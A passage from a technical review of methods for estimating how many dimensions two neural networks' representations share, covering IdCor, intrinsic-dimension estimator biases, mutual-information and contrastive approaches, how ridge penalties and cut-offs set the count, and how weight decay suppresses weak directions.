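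Their synthetic tests used 5,000 samples. For two coordinates on a spiral, the squared linear correlation was 0.01 and IdCor was 0.98. They then compared tables of four variables, where none, two or all four variables in the second table were trigonometric functions of the first. The expected joined dimensions are 8, 6 and 4, so the correct scores are 0, 0.5 and 1:

| Variables in the second table that depend on the first | Correct IdCor | TwoNN, Gaussian data | Levina–Bickel (k = 100), Gaussian data | TwoNN, uniform data |
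|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| All four | 1 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.92 |

CCA gave 0.02 in all three Gaussian cases, so IdCor detects dependence that CCA misses. IdCor is much less reliable for counting shared dimensions. With four shared variables, it yields a count of about 2.7 on Gaussian data when used with TwoNN, and a lower count with the Levina–Bickel estimator.

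For the last hidden representations of nine trained image encoders on 30,000 ImageNet images, IdCor between different encoders averaged 0.87, compared with 0.46 for SVCCA and 0.43 for linear CKA. On news images and their captions, IdCor between an image encoder and a text encoder averaged 0.66, while the linear and nonlinear baselines averaged between 0.25 and 0.29. All the baselines gave high scores only for pairs of encoders of the same type of data.

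However, a high IdCor between image networks may not result from training. If two networks each map the images smoothly and without merging any of them, then X, Y and the joined table all have the same dimension as the image manifold, so the correct IdCor is 1. Basile and colleagues passed handwritten digits through 15 random, untrained layers of 784 units and compared the output with the original pixels. IdCor stayed above 0.75 however nonlinear they made the layers. They acknowledge that this insensitivity makes IdCor less informative about geometry. To attribute a shared dimension to learning, an analyst should therefore compare it with the value for untrained networks.

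The score can be well above 0 even when two representations are unrelated. In the shuffled controls, each encoder's representations were paired with a randomly reordered copy of themselves, for which the correct score is 0. Across nine encoders, the scores averaged 0.17 and ranged from −0.10 to 0.39. The highest came from ResNet-18, a convolutional network. Since the original and reordered tables have the same dimension d, a score of 0.39 means that the dimension of the joined table was estimated at 1.61d instead of 2d. The p-values were high, so the test correctly found no dependence, but a reader who saw only the score would have concluded that the two tables shared 39% of their dimensions.

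A mid-range IdCor score is also ambiguous. When the researchers shuffled a growing share of the captions in another set of image–caption pairs, the score fell almost linearly. A score of half the maximum could therefore mean that half the dimensions correspond for every input, or that all of them correspond for about half the inputs.

### The Lipschitz objection

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that neighbour-based estimates do not track the manifold dimension of network layers at all. Their proof concerns *Lipschitz* maps, which have some constant L such that no two points end up more than L times as far apart as they started. It has three steps:

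1. All the points within distance ρ of an input x land within distance Lρ of its output. The ball around the output therefore contains at least as large a share of the data as the ball around x.
2. If the data have dimension d near x, the share inside the input ball shrinks like ρ^d as ρ goes to zero.
3. The share inside the output ball can shrink no faster than this, apart from a constant factor that depends on L. The dimension at the output is therefore at most d.

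Linear and convolutional layers, common activation functions, pooling, residual additions and normalisation are all Lipschitz. Standard self-attention, the operation by which transformers combine tokens, is Lipschitz only for bounded inputs. Operations with sudden jumps, such as selecting the few highest-scoring options, are not Lipschitz. In a network made of Lipschitz layers, the true dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next.

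Yet Schulte and Rügamer find that the estimates rise through the early layers of convolutional networks, vision transformers and three language models, including Llama 3.1 8B. For the convolutional networks, they used TwoNN on 500 images from each of seven ImageNet classes, and the rise remained when they looked at each class separately. For the language models, they used 10,000 text prompts and Gride, a variant of TwoNN that also compares more distant neighbours.

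Researchers often treat these estimates as lower bounds that still allow comparisons between layers. Schulte and Rügamer reject this defence too. An estimate that was too low but always increased with the true value could not rise while the true value stayed level or fell.

The contradiction is clearest for convolutional networks, where the measurements cover whole layers. For the transformers, the researchers followed one token's vector from layer to layer. That vector also depends on the other tokens in the layer before, so its true dimension can rise without violating the theorem. Schulte and Rügamer also prove that the strict dimension of a language model's representations is zero in every layer, because there are only countably many possible prompts. Any positive estimate for text therefore describes the data at the scale of the distances between neighbouring points in the sample.

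Scale also explains how an estimate can rise through a Lipschitz layer. For 1,000 random points on a strip 1,000 units long and 0.01 wide, TwoNN gives about 1, because neighbours are much further apart than the strip is wide. If a layer stretches the width 100,000-fold, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to 2. The true dimension is 2 throughout, but the points were too sparse for TwoNN to detect the strip's original width.

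Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates mostly reflect this kind of change. In the language models' early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, so their ratios move towards 1. If the distances from a point to its two nearest neighbours grow from 1 and 1.5 to 3 and 3.5, the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.17, and the estimate from that point rises from 2.5 to 6.5. Layer width cannot be the cause, because it is 4,096 throughout. The average cosine similarity between prompts also barely changes in these layers. But the entropy of the spectrum, which measures how evenly variance is spread across linear directions, rises and falls much as the estimates do. They conclude that the estimates reflect this spread, which would make the estimates closer to an effective dimension than to a manifold dimension. The evidence is a resemblance between curves, so it supports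 their conclusion but does not prove it.

### What the bias does to a difference of three estimates

The estimates are also far too low in high dimensions. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points uniformly from balls of known dimension and found that both TwoNN and the Levina–Bickel estimator underestimated the dimension, by drastically more as the true dimension increased. With a fixed number of points, even the nearest neighbours in a high-dimensional space are far away, so the estimators no longer measure a small neighbourhood.

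Calibration against simulated data can help, but it adds assumptions. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (Huang, Chen and Chung, 2026) tested an estimator that compares distances and angles with simulated references. On data generated with 70 dimensions, in which some points had much larger values overall than others, the estimate was 22.8. Matching the spread of the angles but not their average raised it to 66.7. In four convolutional networks, the same change shifted the peak estimate by 100 to 214 dimensions.

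For a shared dimension, the three errors do not cancel. If b is the shortfall of each estimate, then

estimated shared dimension = true shared dimension − b(X) − b(Y) + b(X⊕Y).

When the networks share little, the joined table has by far the highest dimension and therefore the largest shortfall. The difference is then too high. One can work out roughly how large this effect is for 5,000 points spread evenly over high-dimensional spheres, with two networks that share nothing:

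| True dimension of each network | Estimate for each | Estimate for the joined table | Apparent shared dimension | Apparent IdCor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 17 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 34 | 55 | 14 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 55 | 85 | 25 | 0.45 |
| 500 | 145 | 215 | 76 | 0.5 |

If the two networks with 100 dimensions were identical, the estimated shared dimension would be 55, so the estimate runs from 25 when nothing is shared to 55 when everything is. Real layers are not evenly covered spheres, and some of Basile and colleagues' shuffled controls were close to zero or negative. But their control of 0.39 for ResNet-18 is about as large as this bias would produce.

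The estimated overlap can also be too low. In the synthetic test where all four variables were shared, TwoNN estimated the joined dimension at 4.88 instead of 4, which lowered the estimated overlap. Rapidly oscillating functions had folded the data so tightly that 5,000 points were too few to resolve the surface.

A simple improvement is to subtract the real joined estimate from the average shuffled one, instead of from d(X) + d(Y), which removes the false overlap between unrelated networks. But for the two identical networks with 100 dimensions, this would give only 85 − 55 = 30, so the result still can't be read as the number of shared dimensions.

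An unusually low joined dimension compared with the shuffled ones is still evidence of dependence, because the real and shuffled tables go through the same biased estimator. But the analyst cannot read the difference as a number of shared variables, or interpret its rise across layers as new shared variables. A layer that only stretches some directions can change all three estimates by different amounts while the true shared dimension stays the same.

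### Counting dimensions with mutual information

Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, use mutual information instead of neighbour distances. Mutual information is the number of bits of information that one table contains about the other, and it does not change when an invertible map, even a nonlinear one, is applied to either table. Their method compresses each table into k numbers and finds the smallest k that preserves the mutual information between them.

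The analyst trains two encoders, one per table, each with k outputs. A third component, the *critic*, scores how well a pair of codes matches. Training adjusts the critic to score true pairs higher than mismatched pairs from the same batch. The training objective, InfoNCE, gives a lower bound on the mutual information. The analyst repeats the training with k = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the estimate stops rising.

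The usual critic takes the dot product of the two codes, and this inflates the count. For Gaussian variables whose canonical pairs u_i and v_i have correlations ρ_i, the ideal score is

Σ [ρ_i u_i v_i − ½ρ_i²(u_i² + v_i²)] / (1 − ρ_i²).

A dot product of the canonical variables can supply the terms u_i v_i, but the squared terms need extra coordinates. Gulati and colleagues show that two extra coordinates are enough, and one was enough in their experiments. Their *hybrid critic* replaces the dot product with a small neural network that takes both codes as input and can compute the squares without a wider bottleneck.

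They tested the method on planted variables, passing them through fixed random networks to produce two tables of 500 variables. With four shared Gaussian variables and 2 bits of mutual information, the estimate levelled off at k = 4 with the hybrid critic and at k = 5 with the dot-product critic. CCA gave the right answer only when the maps to the 500 variables were linear. A harder test had one planted variable behind each table, and the joint values of the two fell into eight overlapping clusters. The estimate correctly levelled off at k = 1 with the hybrid critic, while the dot-product critic needed several dimensions.

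Training a new model for every k is slow, so they also propose a one-shot version:

1. Choose a k well above the expected answer, such as 64.
2. Train one model with the hybrid critic, and keep the version with the highest mutual information on held-out data.
3. Compute the covariances between the two encoders' outputs and take the singular values of that table.
4. Report the participation ratio of the singular values.

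With about 1,000 samples, this estimate gave the correct dimension in both of the tests above. It also recovered two dimensions from videos of a single pendulum and four from videos of a double pendulum, using past frames as one table and future frames as the other. With independent noise added to the synthetic tables, the TwoNN and Levina–Bickel estimates rose towards 500, the number of observed variables. The new estimate stayed close to the planted value because independent noise in one table carries no information about the other.

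The one-shot version is still a soft count. Singular values of 1 and 0.5 give 1.8, or 1.5 if they are squared first, which is equally defensible. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that there is no prior reason to prefer their choice. All the choices agree when the shared variables are equally strong, as they were in most of the Gaussian tests.

The method fails when there are too few samples, when the batches are too small, or when each dimension carries too little information. Spreading 2 bits evenly over four Gaussian variables requires a correlation of 0.71 in each. Over 64 variables, the correlation is only 0.21, which is much harder to detect. *Simultaneous Dimensionality Reduction for Extracting Useful Representations of Large Empirical Multimodal Datasets* (2024) describes a related test of mutual-information estimators, with about 3.3 bits spread over a growing number of dimensions.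 Dot-product critics began to deteriorate at 32 dimensions, while critics that process both tables jointly began to deteriorate at about 128.

Two similar networks present the opposite problem, because they may share more information than InfoNCE can measure. Its estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 8 bits for a batch of 256. If two networks share 100 dimensions with a correlation of 0.9 in each, every dimension carries about 1.2 bits and the total is 120. A sweep over k could then level off at about seven dimensions because of the batch size alone. A plateau that moves with larger batches would reveal this, but no feasible batch is large enough to measure 120 bits. Other estimators lack this ceiling but have larger random errors. The one-shot version may work better, since its dimension estimate stayed near 2 for the single pendulum even as the information estimate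 approached 8 bits, although long training slowly inflated the dimension estimate.

The method also needs some independent noise in the two tables, as Gulati and colleagues point out, because the mutual information between exact continuous functions of the same variable is infinite. Most trained networks are deterministic, so when two of them are given the same images, there may be no finite value at which the curve should level off. An analyst could add noise to the activations, but the amount of noise would then partly determine how many weak dimensions count. None of the published tests of this method compares two trained networks, so it would be sensible to try it first on activations with a planted overlap.

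### A theorem about contrastive learning

*Contrastive learning* can find the shared dimension, at least in theory. It trains two encoders to give similar codes to paired inputs, such as an image and its caption, and dissimilar codes to mismatched ones. Gui, Ma and Ma (2025) prove in *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* that the ideal codes have the same dimension as the variables the paired inputs share, even if the encoders have more outputs.

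Codes with too few dimensions lose information that would help identify the true partner, while extra dimensions add variation private to one side, so paired codes no longer match exactly. In one example, two tables of 20 variables have two variables in common, and encoders with three outputs still learned codes with a dimension of about two.

The theorem assumes that:

- some pair of encoders gives exactly matching codes, up to scale, and also captures the maximum mutual information;
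- the encoders can be any measurable functions, a much wider class than real networks of fixed size;
- training minimises the loss for unlimited data;
- training also optimises the *temperature*, a setting that controls how sharply the loss separates matched from mismatched pairs.

The first assumption is the hardest for two trained networks to meet. It requires that each network's activations determine the shared variables without error, but real networks probably represent many of them only approximately. The theorem does not specify how strong a partly shared variable must be to count toward the shared dimension.

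Gui and colleagues define the dimension of a code as the smallest number of linear coordinates from which a one-to-one measurable map can produce it. Without a further condition such as continuity, any code would have at most one dimension under this definition, because interleaving the decimal digits of two numbers is a one-to-one measurable map that packs both into one. The theorem supports a useful count only if the maps are regular enough to exclude such packing.

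The experiments are more reassuring, although they cover only low dimensions. Gui and colleagues planted five shared variables in two tables of 20 variables each and trained encoders on 10,000 pairs. The estimated dimension of the codes approached five and levelled off as they added outputs, whether the relation was linear or nonlinear. On measurements of RNA and proteins from the same bone marrow cells, the estimate never exceeded ten, even with 29 outputs. They used the Levina–Bickel estimator for both results. Its bias is small at five dimensions, but it would give a figure far too low for two networks that share hundreds of dimensions, even if the encoders had learned the ideal codes.

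## Dimension produced by the estimator's regularisation

Analysts usually regularise CCA by adding a penalty, dropping weak directions or limiting the rank of a map, because they have too few inputs to get a stable answer otherwise. Each of these choices also sets how much variance a direction needs before it counts, so the reported dimension may come from the choice and not from the networks.

### From CCA to Procrustes

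CCA's division by the variance along each direction is unstable when variances are tiny, and impossible when a layer has more units than inputs. *Ridge CCA* avoids the problem by adding a constant κ, the penalty, to every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix before the division. Instead of the ordinary correlation between two weighted sums u and v, it maximises

cov(u, v) / √((var(u) + κ‖a‖²)(var(v) + κ‖b‖²)),

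where ‖a‖² and ‖b‖² are the sums of the squared weights. A weighted sum needs large weights to pick up a faint direction, and the extra terms make large weights costly.

Suppose a principal direction with variance λ in network A has correlation ρ with one of variance μ in network B, and neither correlates with anything else. The modified correlation is then

ρ × √(λ/(λ+κ)) × √(μ/(μ+κ)).

With a penalty of 0.01, a perfectly shared direction gets a modified correlation of 0.99 if its variance in both networks is 1, 0.5 if its variance is 0.01, and 0.01 if its variance is 0.0001. An analyst who counts modified correlations above 0.5 therefore counts a perfectly shared direction only if its variance exceeds the penalty.

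Williams and colleagues use the penalty to connect CCA with Procrustes alignment. They replace XᵀX, the covariance matrix up to a constant, with (1−α)XᵀX + αI, where I is the identity matrix and α runs from 0 to 1. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary CCA. At α = 1 only the identity matrix is left, so the alignment allows only rotations and reflections, as in Procrustes. Values in between act like a penalty of α/(1−α) on XᵀX. The method is nearly invariant to stretching in directions with much more variance than this penalty, and hardly corrects for it in directions with much less. Raising α to get a more stable result therefore also changes which differences between the networks count.

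The modified correlations shrink towards zero as the penalty grows, regardless of what the networks share. Kornblith and colleagues therefore divide the sum of the squared correlations by an upper bound on that sum. With a suitable bound and the same very large penalty on both networks, the score becomes linear CKA. Dividing by a bound makes scores comparable across penalties, but the result is between 0 and 1, not a number of dimensions.

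### Effective degrees of freedom

The sum of squares itself does behave like a soft count of shared directions. Kornblith and colleagues write it as

Σ_i Σ_j [λ_i/(λ_i+κ_A)] × [μ_j/(μ_j+κ_B)] × w_ij²,

where λ_i and μ_j are the eigenvalues of the two networks, κ_A and κ_B are their penalties, and w_ij is the correlation between A's i-th principal direction and B's j-th, as in the formula for the ENSD.

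Now suppose that B contains everything in A, so that weighted sums of B's units can reproduce each of A's directions exactly, and that only A has a penalty. The second factor is then 1. For each direction in A, the squared correlations with B's directions add up to 1, because together they explain all of its variance. The double sum reduces to

d(κ) = Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i+κ).

Statisticians call this sum the *effective degrees of freedom* of a ridge regression. A direction adds nearly 1 if its variance is far above the penalty, one half if the two are equal, and almost nothing if its variance is far below. Comparing two identical networks with the same penalty on both gives the same total if the analyst adds up the modified correlations without squaring them, so the count depends on the penalty even when the networks share everything.

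### A spectrum with a gap and one without

How strongly it depends on the penalty is a matter of the spectrum. The table compares eigenvalues that fall as 1/i², so that the tenth is a hundredth of the first, with a spectrum of twenty eigenvalues of 1 and 980 of 0.00000001:

| Penalty | 1/i², without end | 1/i², first 1,000 eigenvalues | Twenty strong, 980 weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 10 |
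| 0.1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 15 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 49 | 48 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 157 | 147 | 20 |
| 0.00001 | 496 | 399 | 21 |
| 0.000001 | 1,570 | 785 | 30 |
| 0.00000001 | 15,707 | 997 | 510 |

For the 1/i² spectrum, a penalty of 0.01 gives 15 dimensions and a penalty of 0.0001 gives about 150. Both counts are correct, but they describe the networks only when reported with their penalties. The other spectrum has a wide gap between its strong and weak directions, so its count stays between 18 and 21 while the penalty changes by a factor of 10,000. It is fair to describe this spectrum as having about twenty dimensions, but that counts only the strong directions, and a small enough penalty would also include the 980 weak ones.

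A *power-law* spectrum, in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/iᵃ, has no gap. If the exponent a is above 1 and the penalty κ lies well inside the range of the eigenvalues, the dimension d(κ) is roughly proportional to κ^(−1/a). Reducing the penalty 100-fold then multiplies the dimension by about 22 if the exponent is 1.5, by 10 if it is 2, and by 4.6 if it is 3. The exponent is a property of the spectrum and does not depend on the penalty. It can be estimated from the sweep, because d(κ) plotted against κ on logarithmic axes is roughly a line of slope −1/a. For 1,000 eigenvalues, the table's values at penalties of 0.01 and 0.0001 give an exponent of 2.03.

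This matters because spectra measured in visual systems are often close to a power law. But real spectra follow such a law only over part of their range, and the fitted exponent depends on which part the analyst chooses. It is safer to publish the whole curve, or the exponent and the range over which it was fitted.

The participation ratio has no penalty to set, so it is easier to reproduce than a count that depends on one. For the 1/i² spectrum it is 2.5, however many further eigenvalues one adds. But its formula has a built-in weighting that happens to favour the first few directions heavily, so it is no closer to being the one true dimension.

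### The scale of the penalty

The effect of a penalty depends on the scale of the matrix it is added to. Tuzhilina, Tozzi and Hastie (2020), in *Canonical correlation analysis in high dimensions with structured regularization*, add the penalty to the covariance matrix, which is XᵀX divided by the number of inputs. Kornblith and colleagues add it to XᵀX itself. With 10,000 inputs, a penalty of 1 on XᵀX is the same as 0.0001 on the covariance matrix.

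Always adding 10 to the diagonal of XᵀX therefore weakens the penalty as the sample grows. If the covariance spectrum is the first 1,000 terms of 1/i², the count rises from 15 with 1,000 inputs to 147 with 100,000, although the networks are the same. The increase looks as if more data had revealed more shared directions.

The scale of the activations has a similar effect. Multiplying all of a layer's activations by ten multiplies its eigenvalues by 100, so at a penalty of 0.01 the count again goes from 15 to 147. Ordinary CCA would give the same result at either scale. To make counts comparable between layers, one can first divide each layer's activations by the square root of their total variance, or set the penalty as a fraction of that variance.

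### Cut-offs, component counts and rank limits

A ridge penalty gives weak directions less weight, while a truncation gives them none. Suppose two networks are identical and the analyst truncates each layer before running CCA, as SVCCA does. Every direction that survives the truncation is perfectly correlated with its copy, so CCA counts exactly as many shared directions as the analyst kept:

| Setting | 1/i², 1,000 eigenvalues | Twenty strong, 980 weak |
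|---|---|---|
| Keep 98% of the variance | 30 | 20 |
| Keep 99% | 57 | 20 |
| Keep 99.9% | 378 | 20 |
| Keep 100 principal components | 100 | 100 |
| Limit the map to rank 10 | 10 | 10 |

Raising the variance cut-off from 98% to 99% nearly doubles the count for the 1/i² spectrum. The other spectrum is insensitive to the cut-off because of the gap between its strong and faint directions. The gap doesn't help when the number of components is fixed, because CCA then counts 80 of the faint directions as well as the 20 strong ones.

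A fixed number of components is often reasonable for purposes other than estimating dimension. Williams and colleagues reduced recordings from each of 48 mouse brain regions to 100 principal components over 1,600 movie frames, to measure distances between regions. An analysis of the reduced data can find at most 100 shared directions between two regions.

A rank limit on a map works the same way. If the best rank is the largest one the analyst tried, it reflects that limit and is not an estimate of the dimension. Stopping rules can also act as cut-offs. For the 1/i² spectrum, a rule that adds directions until the next one explains less than 0.1% of the variance stops at 24, and a threshold of 0.01% stops at 77. Settings can also interact. Wu and Pillow's best rank rose from 4 to 7 after they added a ridge penalty.

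Adjusting an estimator's regularisation does not always fix a poor result. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers from different random starts and checked whether each layer was most similar to the same layer of another network. SVCCA with a 99% cut-off, scored by its mean correlation, found the right layer 9.9% of the time, compared with 99.3% for CKA. None of the other cut-offs they tried revealed the order of the layers either, so the failure was not specific to the 99% cut-off.

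### A concept subspace of about 70 dimensions

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, give a careful example of a dimension that depends on a cut-off. They studied how the language model Llama-3-8B infers a task from examples in its prompt. They measured a subspace within a single model, not one shared by two networks, but their method has the same kind of setting.

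Each of their prompts gave 12 examples of a relation, such as country and capital, followed by a query. They used 34 relations with 90 held-out queries each, took the activations at the query token in layer 30, and computed the cross-covariance between these activations and vectors representing the correct answers. They kept the fewest directions that accounted for 98% of the sum of the squared singular values, which came to 68 to 73 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions.

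The model's predictions depend on the subspace. Tang and colleagues ran the model on prompts with scrambled examples, which lowered its accuracy from 66.0% to 40.0%. They then replaced part of the layer's activations with those from the intact prompts. Replacing a 73-dimensional subspace restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while replacing the other 4,023 dimensions restored none. When they transferred one relation into another's prompt, the learned subspace redirected 58.8% of predictions, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size.

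As they used more examples to estimate the subspace, the count fell from 69 to 61 and then stayed at 61 or 62. They attribute the higher early values to noisy weak directions that a small sample fails to suppress. When they varied the number of examples in the prompt from 2 to 12, the count stayed between 68 and 74.

These checks varied the data and the prompts but held the cut-off at 98%. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the data do not determine one exact rank, and that the absolute number depends on the estimator and the threshold. Their conclusion that the subspace is small compared with 4,096 dimensions is well supported, but the figure of 70 is not a fixed property of the model. The replacement experiments do not show that 40 dimensions would have been too few or 150 too many.

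A 98% threshold is ambiguous because it can refer to the sum of the squared singular values or to their plain sum. If singular values fall as 1/i over 1,000 directions, reaching 98% takes 30 directions for the sum of squares and about 860 for the plain sum.

### Noise as an unintended ridge

Penalties and cut-offs usually lower the estimated dimension, but noise can raise it. Noise with the same variance σ² in every direction adds σ² to every eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, just as a ridge penalty adds a constant to each eigenvalue. This flattens the spectrum and moves the participation ratio towards the number of units.

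The 1/i² spectrum with 1,000 eigenvalues has a participation ratio of 2.5. Adding noise with a variance of 0.00001 per direction leaves the ratio at 2.5, but noise with a variance of 0.007 raises it to 65. A gap in the spectrum only partly prevents this increase. The stronger noise raises the participation ratio of the spectrum with twenty strong directions from 20 to 36.

Noise can make each network look higher-dimensional while making the two appear to share less under CCA. If the noise in the two networks is independent, it adds σ² to both sets of variances but leaves the cross-covariance between them unchanged. With unlimited inputs, CCA on the noisy tables therefore gives exactly the same values as ridge CCA on the clean tables with a penalty of σ².

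Most trained networks are deterministic, but averaging their states over a sample of contexts introduces noise. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight small language models, each with 12 layers of 768 units, that differed only in their random initialisation and the order of their training data. For each layer, Oskin built a table with one row per token. Each row held the average state that entered the layer's feed-forward block when that token stood at a fixed position in different contexts. Averaging over m contexts leaves an error in each row with variance σ²/m, where σ² measures how much a token's state changes with its context.

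Across the eight models, σ² varied by a factor of 700. It tended to be larger in better models, because the states of their tokens depend more on context. Oskin used the participation ratio to show that the representations of the poorly trained models had collapsed. Averaged over the first five layers, the ratio was between 98 and 107 in the five models that trained properly and between 30 and 46 in the three that did not. Noise could in principle have produced this difference.

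To find out, Oskin used a split-half estimate:

1. Divide the contexts into two halves with none in common.
2. Build a table from each half, with the same tokens in the same order.
3. Compute the cross-covariance between the two tables and average it with its transpose.
4. Compute the participation ratio from the eigenvalues of the result.

Independent errors cancel on average, as in Chun and colleagues' correction for measurement noise. Splitting the contexts changed every model's participation ratio by less than one, so noise had not caused the difference. Noise that varies 700-fold can evidently be harmless if even its largest value is small compared with the signal.

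Oskin also mentions the opposite bias, in which too few rows make the participation ratio too low. Splitting the contexts cannot remove this bias because both halves contain the same tokens. It needs a correction for the number of rows.

Splitting also works for comparisons between networks. Xiong and colleagues prove that estimating their CKA-like distance from separate trials gives an unbiased result, and that noise adds to the estimate's variance only through terms that share an input. But when two language models average over the same contexts, their remaining errors may be correlated, and CCA could count those errors as shared directions. Giving each model a different half of the contexts avoids this.

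### Why regularise at all

Given all this, it may seem best to use no penalty. But when inputs are scarce, leaving it out is usually worse. Suppose two layers have 1,000 units each, the analyst has 1,001 inputs, and both measured spectra fall as 1/i². The shuffling argument used earlier for the ENSD also applies here. For unrelated networks, it puts the average sum of squared modified correlations at d_A(κ) × d_B(κ)/(n−1), which gives:

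| Penalty | Two identical networks | Two unrelated networks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 78 | 21 |
| 0.01 | 7.4 | 0.2 |

Without a penalty, identical networks are indistinguishable from chance. With a penalty of 0.01, the estimate for chance is only 3% of the estimate for identical networks. The estimate of 7.4 badly understates how many directions identical networks share, but it is evidence that they share something.

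A penalty can also improve predictions on new data. Tuzhilina and colleagues compared brain activity during a gambling task with nine self-reported measures of mood and behaviour in 153 people. They had 90,368 brain measurements per person, so ordinary CCA was impossible. They tried penalties from 0.001 to 100,000, increasing tenfold each time, and chose the one with the highest ordinary correlation on held-out people. The modified correlation would have been a poor criterion because it always falls as the penalty grows, while the held-out correlation can rise.

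The best held-out correlation was 0.11 with all the measurements and 0.148 with the measurements averaged within 229 brain regions. The whole search was then repeated inside each of 11 splits of the data, and the chosen penalty was tested on people not used to choose it. The first correlation barely changed, at 0.105. The second fell to 0.044, with wide error bands, so much of the original 0.148 probably came from choosing a penalty that scored well by chance.

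Williams and colleagues think a penalty is usually needed because covariance matrices are often close to singular. They found that distances that allow any linear map need more inputs to settle than distances that restrict the map. Kornblith and colleagues accept that a well-chosen penalty improves a map between networks on new inputs, but object that it makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous. They add that choosing the penalty by cross-validation would make the estimate depend on sample size.

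Both positions are reasonable because they concern different goals. Cross-validation selects the penalty that predicts best, which is not necessarily the right penalty for counting dimensions. With more inputs, the selected penalty is usually smaller and lets in more directions, so the dimension count tends to grow with the sample even if the networks stay the same.

### Testing whether a setting produced the number

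An analyst can test for this with four steps, all of which use the same method as the original estimate:

1. Put the layers on a common scale, then vary the setting over several orders of magnitude and plot the count at each value.
2. Repeat the sweep on two separate halves of the inputs.
3. Repeat it on synthetic tables with a known number of shared directions.
4. Report the range of counts, together with the settings that produced it.

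The sweep takes little computation because one singular value decomposition of each layer is enough for every penalty. Changing the penalty only changes the weights of the directions. Tuzhilina and colleagues use a related shortcut, replacing a very wide table with a square one that has as many columns as there are inputs and gives the same ridge correlations. This let them analyse all 90,368 measurements in 20 seconds. For a variance cut-off, each step of the sweep should reduce the variance left out by the same factor, such as from 10% to 1% to 0.1%, because steps from 97% to 98% to 99% of variance kept cover too little of the range.

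A flat stretch over several orders of magnitude suggests a gap, and a steady slope suggests a power law. Oskin recommends plotting the distribution before choosing any threshold, after four measurements in the same project failed because of badly placed cut-offs. In one, a range set by the 1st and 99th percentiles discarded the top 1% of a unit's responses, which was the whole signal for a selective unit.

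The two halves show how much of the variation is sampling error. If they differ as much as two settings do, the analyst can learn little from the difference between the settings. The directions need comparing too, because both halves could give a count of 50 but pick out different subspaces. In one of Oskin's measurements, the lists of the eight tokens that most strongly drive a unit agreed 64% of the time between two samples of eight contexts, and 86% with 96 contexts in each. Two methods can't be expected to agree better than one method agrees with itself across samples. If the halves agree but both give lower counts than the full set, the number of inputs is still limiting the result.

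The planted test uses two random tables with the same numbers of inputs and units as the real ones and matching spectra. The two tables share a chosen number of directions, and the rest are independent. Sampling spreads out eigenvalues, so the analyst should adjust the spectrum used to generate the tables until their measured eigenvalues match the real ones.

The table shows what such a test would find for the 1/i² spectrum with 1,000 eigenvalues, if the planted directions are the strongest ones and inputs are unlimited. Each entry is the sum of the modified correlations:

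| Directions planted | Penalty 0.01 | Penalty 0.0001 | Penalty 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.6 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 14 | 78 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 147 | 785 |

With a penalty of 0.01, the estimate is nearly the same for 100 shared directions as for 1,000. The smallest penalty separates the two much better, but on a real sample it would also let in the most noise. The analyst should therefore include a run with nothing planted, which plays the same role as a permutation null. The estimate also depends on where the directions are planted. With a penalty of 0.01, ten shared directions at the top of the spectrum give an estimate of 7.6, while ten at positions 101 to 110 give 0.09. Planting some directions high in the spectrum and some low shows which ones the method would miss.

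If the count from the real networks matches the synthetic counts for any number of planted directions from 100 to 1,000, the result is the range "100 to 1,000". If the sweep gave a sloping line, the report should include the line, its exponent and the range of penalties. For the 1/i² example, that would be "15 to 147 dimensions for penalties from 0.01 down to 0.0001 times the largest eigenvalue, with an exponent of about 2".

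## Dimension produced by how the networks were trained

Even when the sample size and estimator settings are sound, an estimate of shared dimension can reflect how the networks were trained more than it reflects the data. Training can confine representations to a few directions, and it can do so in much the same way in every network. The networks may use so few directions because the data have only that many important ones, or because weight decay, the initial weights or the number of labels limited the number.

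### Why weight decay removes weak directions

Weight decay adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that, for a single matrix, this sum equals the sum of the squared singular values. The penalty shrinks small singular values but never removes them, because its gradient shrinks along with them. But networks multiply several matrices, and the penalty acts differently on a product.

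The smallest example is a linear network with two weights, a and b, that turns an input x into abx:

1. The output depends only on the product m = ab, while the penalty is (λ/2)(a² + b²), where λ is the strength of the weight decay.
2. For a given positive m, the cheapest choice is a = b = √m, because a² + b² is never less than 2ab. The penalty is then λm.
3. The pull towards zero is therefore λ, however small m becomes.
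4. Suppose the data alone would set m to s, with a loss of ½(m−s)². Training now minimises ½(m−s)² + λm. The minimum is at s−λ if s is larger than λ, and at zero otherwise.

With matrices, the same thing happens to each singular value of the product. Balzano, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures in the Training and Adaptation*, describe how training a linear network on whitened inputs amounts to matching the product of its weight matrices to one target matrix, computed from the data. Two matrices with weight decay λ subtract λ from each singular value of the target and set the smaller ones to zero. With three matrices, a singular value m costs (3λ/2)m^(2/3), which is harsher still on small values. For λ = 0.2, the best solutions are:

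| Singular value of the target | One matrix | Product of two | Product of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |

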